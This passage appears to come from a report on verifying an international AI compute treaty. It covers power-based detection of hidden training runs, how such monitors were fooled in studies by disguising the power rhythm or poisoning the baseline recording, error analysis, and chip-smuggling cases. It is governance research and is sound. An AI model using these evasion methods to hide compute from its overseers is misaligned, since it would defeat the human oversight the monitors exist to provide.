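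Inspectors who visited only Iraq's declared nuclear sites missed its secret weapons programme. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) later included inspections that a state cannot refuse among its options for strengthening nuclear safeguards. It also listed a right of access to undeclared sites, which State A needs in the invented case.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

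A different solution is to trigger inspections automatically, based on monitoring data, so that no government has to make an accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recommends a new AI treaty organisation with a global monitoring network. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators supply voluntarily. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection. The researchers favour this approach because governments tend not to demand inspections of a violator backed by a great power.

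The proposal draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In that database, international organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. This pattern supports a permanent network, but it does not show that automatic inspections would work. The test-ban organisation has a network of 337 facilities, but a government must still request an inspection and win 30 votes for it. The organisation's technical staff may not draw conclusions about whether a state has complied.

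The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets the Council consider an inspection based on the technical body's analysis, without a request from any state, but the members must still agree unanimously. An automatic trigger would remove that vote.

How well this worked would depend on the rate of false alarms, and the Uppsala proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to future work. Suppose software checks each of a country's 1,000 monitored sites once a week and wrongly reports an anomaly in only one check out of 1,000. The 52,000 checks a year would still produce about 52 false alarms, more than twice the draft's limit on inspections. If the country also committed two real breaches and the software caught both, only 2 of 54 alarms, or about 4%, would be genuine.

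By the formula for W and M, a 4% chance of a breach could justify an inspection if a needless visit did little harm. But inspections take up scarce experts' time and expose commercial and military secrets. Frequent false alarms would also lead people to ignore the system. Rivals could exploit the system, for example by running unusual but legal workloads until the inspectors had used up their annual quota.

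A second, independent check would help a great deal. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten and correctly confirmed 80% of real breaches, about five false alarms and 1.6 real breaches would remain in an average year. Roughly one inspection in four would then find a breach. However, the second check would miss one real breach in five. The calculation also holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons, which would not be true of two meters on the same power cable.

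Even a well-calibrated network would have blind spots. An operator that supplies readings voluntarily can stop, and a hidden site with its own generators may not appear in the grid data. A state could also learn the trigger level and stay just below it.

The best use of automation is probably to open a case. An anomaly could automatically oblige the operator to preserve its records and the state to answer a clarification request. If a second source corroborated the anomaly, an inspection would follow unless a large majority of the Council voted to stop it, with the accused state excluded from the vote. This would spare governments the political consequences of accusing a rival while still letting people catch obvious errors. The procedure would need a Council with many more than two members.

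### Matching decisions to standards

The following table is a synthesis and does not come from any treaty. It adds to the five standards a distinction between reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which means a serious possibility worth checking, and reasonable grounds to believe a breach occurred, which is the standard the OPCW's investigators use. The table omits declarations that inspectors could not verify compliance, because those are a separate decision.

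A finding that a state itself carried out illegal training requires the strongest proof, because under the draft such training is presumed to aim at superintelligence and the penalties may include force. Emergency action requires slightly less, because governments could seldom get fully conclusive proof in time. But requiring only "credible evidence" would leave too much to the judgement of a frightened government.

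| Decision | Suggested standard | What would meet it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Send a clarification request | A specific and plausible concern | The power estimate for the undeclared building |
| Open a formal inquiry | A plausible complaint, with support that the treaty body can check | The shipping record, once the carrier has produced its own copy |
| Hold a challenge inspection | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach at a named site, from two independent sources | The power estimate together with the contractor's account |
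| Publish an investigators' report that names a responsible state | Reasonable grounds to believe that it committed the breach | Corroborated evidence that the shipment reached the building, after State B has had a chance to reply |
| Find that a state kept undeclared chips or failed to stop an illegal run | Clear and convincing evidence | For possession, an inspectors' count of more than 16 H100-equivalents and no entry in the register |
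| Find that a government itself carried out illegal training | Fully conclusive evidence | Proof of the run's size, the lack of an exception and the government's role |
| Recommend Protective Actions | Fully conclusive evidence of a dangerous breach, and good reason to think that milder measures would fail | Nothing in the present file |
| Take emergency action before a finding | Clear and convincing evidence of an imminent danger, which the acting state must give to the Council afterwards | Nothing in the present file |

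## Measuring chips, power and training runs

In the invented case, State A's power estimate helps justify both a clarification request and a challenge inspection, so the treaty body needs to know how reliable it is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, divides the monitoring of nuclear tests into three tasks: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion, and estimating its size. An investigator measuring compute has to do similar things: find the data centre, establish that its chips are training a model and not running inference, and estimate the total FLOP. A method that works for one task may be useless for the others.

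### Estimating capacity from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images. Analysts look for cooling equipment in images sharp enough to show individual fans. They estimate each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Multiplying this by the number of units gives the site's cooling capacity, and dividing that by an overhead factor gives the "IT power", the electricity that the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

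According to the product specifications, such an estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. When Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned its model on the same comparison data. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

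Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Satellite images show construction best. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The outside of a data centre changes much less once it has a roof. According to the same study, such images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or following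 their daily operation. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW, the study cites capacity estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW based on cooling equipment.

Small sites are easy to miss. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing. The building in State B draws about 12 MW. For reasons like this, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

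State A used thermal images. Nearly all the electricity that a data centre consumes ends up as heat, so a building's heat is a reasonable guide to its power use when the image was taken. But State A's range of 9 to 15 MW is surprisingly narrow. If its method were only as accurate as Epoch's method for cooling equipment, an estimate of 12 MW would imply a range of 8.6 to 16.8 MW, and the true figure would fall outside that range one time in five. The treaty body should ask how State A tested its method and how often it expects the true figure to fall within its range.

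Electricity records can help verify a site's power supply. In Memphis, the local utility reported that Colossus received 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one, with another 150 MW to follow from a third. The Federation of American Scientists had inferred about 150 MW for the third substation from its size in satellite images. But these records don't cover a site's own generators. Aerial photographs of Colossus in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. State B could also falsify the records if it owns the utility.

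### From megawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and other equipment need power too. If each installed chip accounts for 1.4 kW in total, a reading of 12 MW corresponds to about 8,600 chips, and State A's range of 9 to 15 MW corresponds to between 6,400 and 10,700 chips. A better instrument, with a 20% margin of error, would narrow this range only slightly, to between 6,900 and 10,300. The shipment of 8,000 chips is consistent with both ranges.

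The assumption of 1.4 kW per chip may matter more than the instrument. Thermal images capture the heat of the whole building, and Epoch AI puts total facility power 20% to 50% above IT power because of cooling and other overheads. If the 1.4 kW covers only the computing equipment, a 12 MW building has 8 to 10 MW for its computers, enough for about 5,700 to 7,100 chips. All 8,000 chips would then need at least 13.4 MW, which is still within State A's range but near the top.

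Inspectors inside the building could count the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. A careful count should be almost exact for the chips present that day, but it does not show how many were there earlier or what they were used for.

Converting a chip count into H100-equivalents introduces new errors. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most uses. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so confusing the two in an inventory could put the total off by a factor of two. Epoch also compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, so the same chips could have different totals under the two measures.

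### Telling training from inference

When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second. Power use rises while they calculate and dips while they communicate. Inference for many users has no such shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect the rhythm with a single power meter for the whole facility. Because the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, the method uses a technique from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

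In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, using five minutes of data and accepting a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity bill is not detailed enough. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to about a third.

If 1% of five-minute periods produced a false alarm, an innocent site would trigger about three false alarms a day. For longer observation, Kimpson and colleagues combine the periods into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

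They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective was to vary drastically how much work the chips did between exchanges, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. The combined test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In small experiments, this method also required 93% more compute to reach the same result. The extra operations would also count toward a FLOP limit, so the developer would nearly double the size of the run it was trying to hide.

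These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers had to invent their own model of how inference uses power. They did not test a battery large enough to erase the signal by smoothing out all the variation. Their meter also detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, and inference on large batches of stored data can follow a similar schedule, as can some non-AI programs.

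Instruments closer to the chip provide more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

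The software had the most trouble detecting training that changes only a small part of a model when the operator mixed it with inference. It caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. The rate rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power as the model's parameters change. The four disguises they tested reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

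Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second readings from nine types of Nvidia chip to identify training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3%. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. This method needs no probe, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones, so Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents tampering.

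Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 8,000 chips would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time.

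The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because inspectors make it on the operator's own chips. Kimpson showed that an operator could make the monitor miss hidden training by secretly training during the recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one type of hidden training completely, without raising any alarms on permitted work. It still recognised undisguised training, so a test using only that would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording, and to test the monitor with disguised training too.

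In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that inspectors would struggle to classify a determined state's chip activity from power use without temporary access to the code. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but they come from simulations, single chips and machines with up to eight chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart with monitoring equipment. Some newer training methods already involve a great deal of inference, because the model generates large numbers of answers and learns from them.

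Network traffic is another clue, because chips that train together exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Operators could still use the groups to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a model across them. Measuring the links between buildings would also help show whether the buildings count as one cluster under the draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second. The volume of traffic does not reveal its content. Network taps could check the content against the operator's declaration, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with them.

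None of these instruments was in State B's building in March, during the training run that State A complains about. A meter that inspectors install in June can detect only later runs.

### Estimating the size of a run

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to measure the compute used in a training run. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. The parameter-based method counts about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data for most language models. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 3.4 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the draft treaty's ceiling.

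Erben and colleagues recommend checking the hardware method's result against the parameter method's. If the first is four times as many FLOP as the second, the operator may have left something out, such as a second model or an abandoned first attempt. The treaty must also define which operations count. Erben and colleagues would count every operation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

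In the invented case, investigators can try only the hardware method. An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is close to 10^15 FLOP per second. If 8,000 chips run at 40% of that speed, they perform a combined 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP after about 3.6 days. The earlier figure of a day and a half assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of top speed. The run would take 4.2 days with 6,900 chips and 2.8 days with 10,300.

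The power estimate shows at most that State B had enough electricity for an illegal training run. It does not show that such a run took place, because inference would use a similar amount of electricity.

A more precise power estimate would barely help State A. On the same assumptions, about 930 chips training throughout March could reach 10^24 FLOP, and they would need only about 1.3 MW. The building would have enough power for that even if State A's estimate were several times too high. State A would do better to look for evidence of what the chips did.

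Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the proposals are a poor fit for such a short run.

### Estimates near the limit

Precision matters much more when an estimate is close to the limit. Suppose investigators eventually learn enough to estimate the March run at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using a method accurate to a factor of two. In seismology, this conventionally means that the true value is between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The run was therefore probably between 0.75 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and may have been legal.

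To calculate the probability of a breach, investigators can assume that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two with 95% confidence, the standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.35. The estimate is 1.5 times the limit, so their logarithms differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which is 1.15 standard deviations. The probability that the run was over the limit is about 87%. The table gives results for other estimates and more accurate methods.

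| Estimated size of run | Accurate to a factor of 2 | Accurate to a factor of 1.5 | Accurate to a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 70% | 81% | 91% |
| 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 87% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 97.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume investigators knew nothing about the size of the run beforehand. That is often unrealistic, since law-abiding developers who want the best legal model will train just below the limit. Suppose investigators had good reason to think the run was either a legal 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP or an illegal 2 × 10^24, and that the legal size was nine times as likely. If they then estimated the run at 1.5 × 10^24, the probability of a breach would be only about 18%.

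An 87% probability would satisfy a balance-of-probabilities standard, but few people would call it fully conclusive. A treaty could avoid some arguments by stating in advance how far above the limit an estimate must be to count as strong evidence of a breach. Cheating would still be risky, because with a method accurate to a factor of two, a state that trained at twice the limit would have only a 1 in 40 chance of a reading below the limit.

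### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons from 1976. Neither ratified it until 1990, but both said they were complying. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, and the two countries argued for years about readings near the limit.

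The analysts converted the strength of the seismic waves into kilotons using a formula based mainly on American tests in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, whereas the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. Specialists had known about the problem since the 1960s, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

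Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed that the formula needed a correction for geology, but they chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

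In 1988, by contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that random error could explain the apparent Soviet violations. Out of more than 200 Soviet tests, about 10 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Such readings would occur even if both countries complied, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should give a reading above it. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also attributed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to neglected geological differences.

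The Carter administration did not invent the bias, which the Alaskan explosion had shown nine years before anyone signed the treaty. But the correction came at a convenient time, and critics of the treaty saw it as a political device. According to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and tests that had looked like 300 kilotons became legal on paper. It adds that within a year new Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit.

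The other side had its own interests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Van der Vink also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it seems. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, provides stronger support. It was among the first to study the readings statistically, and these studies found them consistent with Soviet compliance.

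In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests over the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new procedures for checking it. One of them used a cable buried near the explosion, which the Reagan administration had promoted as more accurate than seismology. When American scientists demonstrated the cable method to Soviet visitors in Nevada in 1988, it measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test had complied, and the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons.

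The treaty's negotiators had foreseen some of this and allowed each country one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because nobody can predict the exact size of an explosion. A compute treaty could make a similar allowance for training runs that slightly overshoot their planned size.

The dispute also shows why repeated readings do not settle a case. Random errors tend to cancel. If one reading is accurate to a factor of two, the average of four independent readings is accurate to a factor of about 1.4, and the average of 100 to a factor of about 1.07. But using the Nevada formula 100 times in Kazakhstan would give the same overestimate every time. Only an explosion of known size at the Soviet site could have shown directly how large the error was.

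Compute estimates can share errors in the same way. Suppose a developer completes a legal run of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and every analyst overestimates it by 40% because they all assume the chips ran faster than they did. A single estimate would be about 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, but uncertain enough to make people careful. The average of 100 such estimates would be just as wrong, but would look like near-certain proof of a breach. The same problem arises if analysts estimate chip counts from ten satellite images using the same figure of 1.4 kW per chip.

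State A could calibrate its thermal method on declared data centres whose power and chips inspectors have already checked, preferably in a similar climate and with similar cooling. Inspectors could also ask an operator to carry out a training run of known size while they measure it. A second method helps if it relies on different assumptions, such as a chip count used to check a power estimate.

### What a measurement report must state

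A measured claim needs enough detail for an opponent's experts to repeat the calculation. The report should cover at least five points:

- **Instrument.** What took the reading, where and when, and who controlled it. For a power meter, this includes how often it took readings and over what period it averaged them.
- **Calibration.** Which known sites or workloads the analysts used to test the method, how large the errors were, and whether they had tuned the method on the same examples.
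- **Method.** Every step from the reading to the conclusion, with each assumption, such as the power per chip, the share of top speed achieved and the number format.
- **Error range.** How often the true value should fall within the range, with random errors and possible shared errors listed separately. A detector needs rates for both missed cases and false alarms, and the observation time to which they apply.
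- **Alternative explanations.** What else could have produced the reading, and what evidence would rule it out.

For the invented case, a sound report would state that the building gave off heat equivalent to 9 to 15 MW when the satellite passed over. If the building is a data centre full of H100-class chips, it could power about 4,300 to 10,700 of them, depending on how much electricity goes to cooling. The report would add that an ordinary factory could give the same reading, and that the images don't show whether anyone trained a model there.

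## Testing documents: chip records, invoices and training logs

Nobody had a power meter in State B's building in March, but buying 8,000 chips and training a model on them would have produced paperwork at the time. A seller invoices the buyer, a carrier issues a receipt for the cargo, an electricity company bills the site, and engineers keep logs so that they can restart a run after a fault. These records can cover dates before any inspector arrived, but people can forge them or leave things out.

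### Who makes each record, and why

| Record | Who makes it, and why | What it can help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state, because the treaty requires it | Which sites and chips the state has admitted to | The state decides what to include |
| Sales record | Chip maker or distributor, to get paid and honour warranties | Type, quantity, serial numbers, first buyer | Does not cover later resale |
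| Customs entry or bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for cargo) | Shipper and carrier, for customs and delivery | Date, route, recipient | The shipper describes the contents |
| End-user certificate | Buyer, to satisfy the seller or a licensing office | Who promised to use the chips, and where | The buyer may be lying |
| Power contract or bill | Electricity supplier, to charge the customer | Site, dates, rough limit on the number of chips | Omits the site's own generators |
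| Training log | Developer's software, to manage the run | Dates, chips used, model size, amount of data | The developer can edit it or withhold other logs |
| Published model report | Developer, for customers and researchers | That the model exists, and sometimes the size of the run | The developer chooses what to publish |

Investigators should ask why a record was made before deciding how far to trust it. Buyers and sellers both have reason to keep warranty files accurate, because either could lose money over a mistake. An end-user certificate is meant to reassure whoever reads it, so a smuggler has a reason to lie in it. A state's declaration is weak evidence for claims that favour the state, but strong evidence of anything damaging it admits.

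People are often franker in private messages. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, Gerut (2026) describes how US prosecutors accused three men of faking end-user certificates to make Chinese customers look like Thai ones. One allegedly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China. Another told him to delete those lines, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Screenshots of the exchange are now in the court records. A company's compliance checks stopped the men's first order, for 750 servers worth $170 million.

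Published model reports can give enough detail to estimate training compute. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, 37 billion parameters used for each token, and about 2.8 million hours of chip time. The parameter-based method gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used H800 chips, which have the same top speed as H100s. To do that much work in the reported time, the chips would have had to average about a third of their top 16-bit speed, which is plausible. But all these numbers come from the developer, and the chip-time total leaves out earlier experiments. Other companies publish less. Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of notable models but had confident estimates for only some.

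### Identifying a document and testing its authenticity

Investigators first need to establish who supposedly wrote the document, when, for whom, and how it reached the treaty body. They should get the original or the issuer's own copy, because accounts of a document can differ. For example, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over server sales to China, but Focus Taiwan's article on the same indictment is headlined *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

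Investigators next test authenticity, meaning whether the named issuer made the document. They can compare its layout, stamps and signature with those on genuine papers from the same office. They can also check whether the signer held the stated post on that date, and whether the reference number fits the issuer's sequence. AI tools make it easy to imitate a layout, so the issuer's own copy is better evidence than a convincing appearance.

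The best-known case of documents failing such a test came shortly before the Iraq war. The United States had accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger, partly on the basis of letters that appeared to record a deal for 500 tonnes a year. In February 2003, the United States gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. On 7 March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic".

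The agency compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited a constitution that the country had long since replaced. These mistakes could be found without laboratory analysis. When the agency asked Iraq for an explanation, Iraq described an official's visit to Niger in February 1999 that it thought might have started the story.

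ElBaradei concluded that the specific allegations were unfounded, but promised to pursue any other evidence that Iraq had tried to import uranium. He was right to leave the question open, because a forged letter does not prove that the accused is innocent. A British inquiry in 2004 defended Britain's similar claim, which it found was based on other intelligence. But American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

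The timing was also a problem, because the agency had asked for the evidence in December 2002 and the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement. A compute treaty could require an accuser to hand over its documents when it makes the accusation.

In the invented case, investigators would get the carrier's copy of the shipping record and check whether the ship or aircraft made the journey it describes. They would also check whether customs offices at both ends have entries for the cargo.

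### Genuine papers with false contents

A document can pass the authenticity test and still be false. For example, a carrier may issue a genuine bill of lading that misdescribes the contents of a crate it never opened. Recent US prosecutions for smuggling AI chips show how investigators can uncover these false statements.

The Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, so the charges against them are proved. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on court documents, puts the number at more than 7,000 chips. That is up to about $23,000 per chip, somewhat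 less than the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, so the dollar value and the chip count are roughly consistent.

Three kinds of evidence supported the case:

- **Shipping papers.** Hsu and others misdescribed the goods and their recipients. According to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, the labels included "adapter modules".
- **Bank records.** Hao Global supposedly bought the chips for resale in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, but it received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. CyberScoop reports that the payments came through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The company itself had "virtually no assets or resources", a prosecutor told reporters, according to KEDT (2025).
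- **Seized goods.** In February 2025 investigators stopped a shipment in Atlanta and could compare its contents with the paperwork.

The bank records were especially useful because the banks made them for their own purposes and had no part in describing the cargo. They also show why investigators should check whether a buyer could plausibly want or afford the chips. EconoTimes reports that in a separate Florida case, prosecutors said the buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

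A larger case, involving Super Micro Computer servers, is only partly proved. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. To convince Super Micro's compliance staff that the servers were still in Southeast Asia, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas.

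An audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the auditors were looking at replicas. Before a government inspection that December, security cameras filmed a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A third defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large. Prosecutors must still prove their case against Liaw and Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant.

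A compute treaty would rely heavily on serial numbers, and the stickers show that the number on a machine's label may not match the chips inside. Inspectors should therefore open a random sample of machines, switch them on and read the serial numbers stored in the chips. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that would prove their own location with a secret digital key, but warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

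Prosecutors also allege that the defendants produced false leases to suggest the buyer had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A power contract would have been a good check on those leases. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, which would need more than 100 MW. The landlord and the electricity supplier would both know whether a site had that much power.

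Even accurate shipping papers may cover only the first part of a chip's journey. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to either country, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. Future shipments should therefore leave more records.

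A treaty body would often need to establish more than these prosecutions proved or alleged. A smuggling conviction shows that somebody exported chips illegally, but prosecutors do not have to prove who installed the chips, how they were used afterwards, or whether the receiving government knew.

### Reconciling chip sales with declared stocks

Investigators can compare a single record with others about the same shipment, or compare all the chips that a country received with all those it declared. Nuclear inspectors do the second kind of comparison with uranium and plutonium. They add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract the amount that left, and compare the result with the amount present. The following figures for State B are invented.

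| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Declared at the start of the year | 40,000 |
| Deliveries, from chip makers' sales records | + 30,000 |
| Approved transfers abroad | − 5,000 |
| Scrapped, with proof | − 1,000 |
| **Expected at the end of the year** | **64,000** |
| Declared at the end of the year | 55,000 |
| **Shortfall** | **9,000** |

The shortfall is large enough to include the 8,000 chips in the shipping record, and State A would probably call it proof of a secret data centre. But there are several other explanations:

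- **Legal small clusters.** Universities and small companies could hold thousands of chips between them in clusters too small for the register.
- **Loss.** Owners may have thrown away broken chips without keeping proof, or thieves may have stolen some.
- **Resale.** A company may have sold chips abroad without approval. That would break the rule on transfers, but the chips would no longer be in State B.
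- **Bad bookkeeping.** Some chips may have arrived after the last update of the register, which can be up to 90 days old. A clerk may also have entered two-chip units as single chips.

A shortfall can have more than one cause. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese case allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. By that count, an investigator who assumed that all 130 had gone there would have overcounted by 56. UN inspectors in Iraq struggled for years with gaps in the country's weapons accounts, partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping full records.

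Errors in the totals matter too. If the sales figure could be wrong by 10% in either direction and the other figures are exact, the true shortfall is between 6,000 and 12,000 chips, so there is a gap even at the low end. But in a country with a million chips, a 1% error in the total would be 10,000 chips, more than the whole shipment in the invented case. National totals are therefore a poor way to find one hidden cluster in a country like the United States or China. Worldwide, Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but that does not mean they are all in secret data centres.

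Smuggling can distort the comparison in the other direction. If customs records list AI chips as "adapter modules", an investigator who adds up AI chip imports will miss them, and the country's records may show no discrepancy. Sales records from the few companies that make the chips are a better starting point than import records.

Matching individual serial numbers avoids much of this trouble. Investigators would have a list of particular missing chips instead of a shortfall of 9,000. They could ask manufacturers which ones had come back under warranty, and ask the first buyers for resale invoices. If nearly all of the 8,000 chips in the shipping record were on the list, it would be much harder to blame the shortfall on bad bookkeeping.

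### Checking a training log

A training log usually records the time, the number of chips, the amount of data processed and the model's progress. Investigators can test whether these entries are consistent by calculating the FLOP per second from the model's size and the data processed per second. The result cannot exceed the chips' combined top speed. The dates should also match the site's power use and when the developer saved copies of the model.

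Scher and Thiergart suggest a stronger test, in which a verifier re-runs part of the declared work and compares the results. The verifier needs the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from the start of that part. Small differences are normal because chips can round numbers differently, so the two sides should agree in advance how closely the results must match. Developers will want to protect their secrets, and the re-run would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

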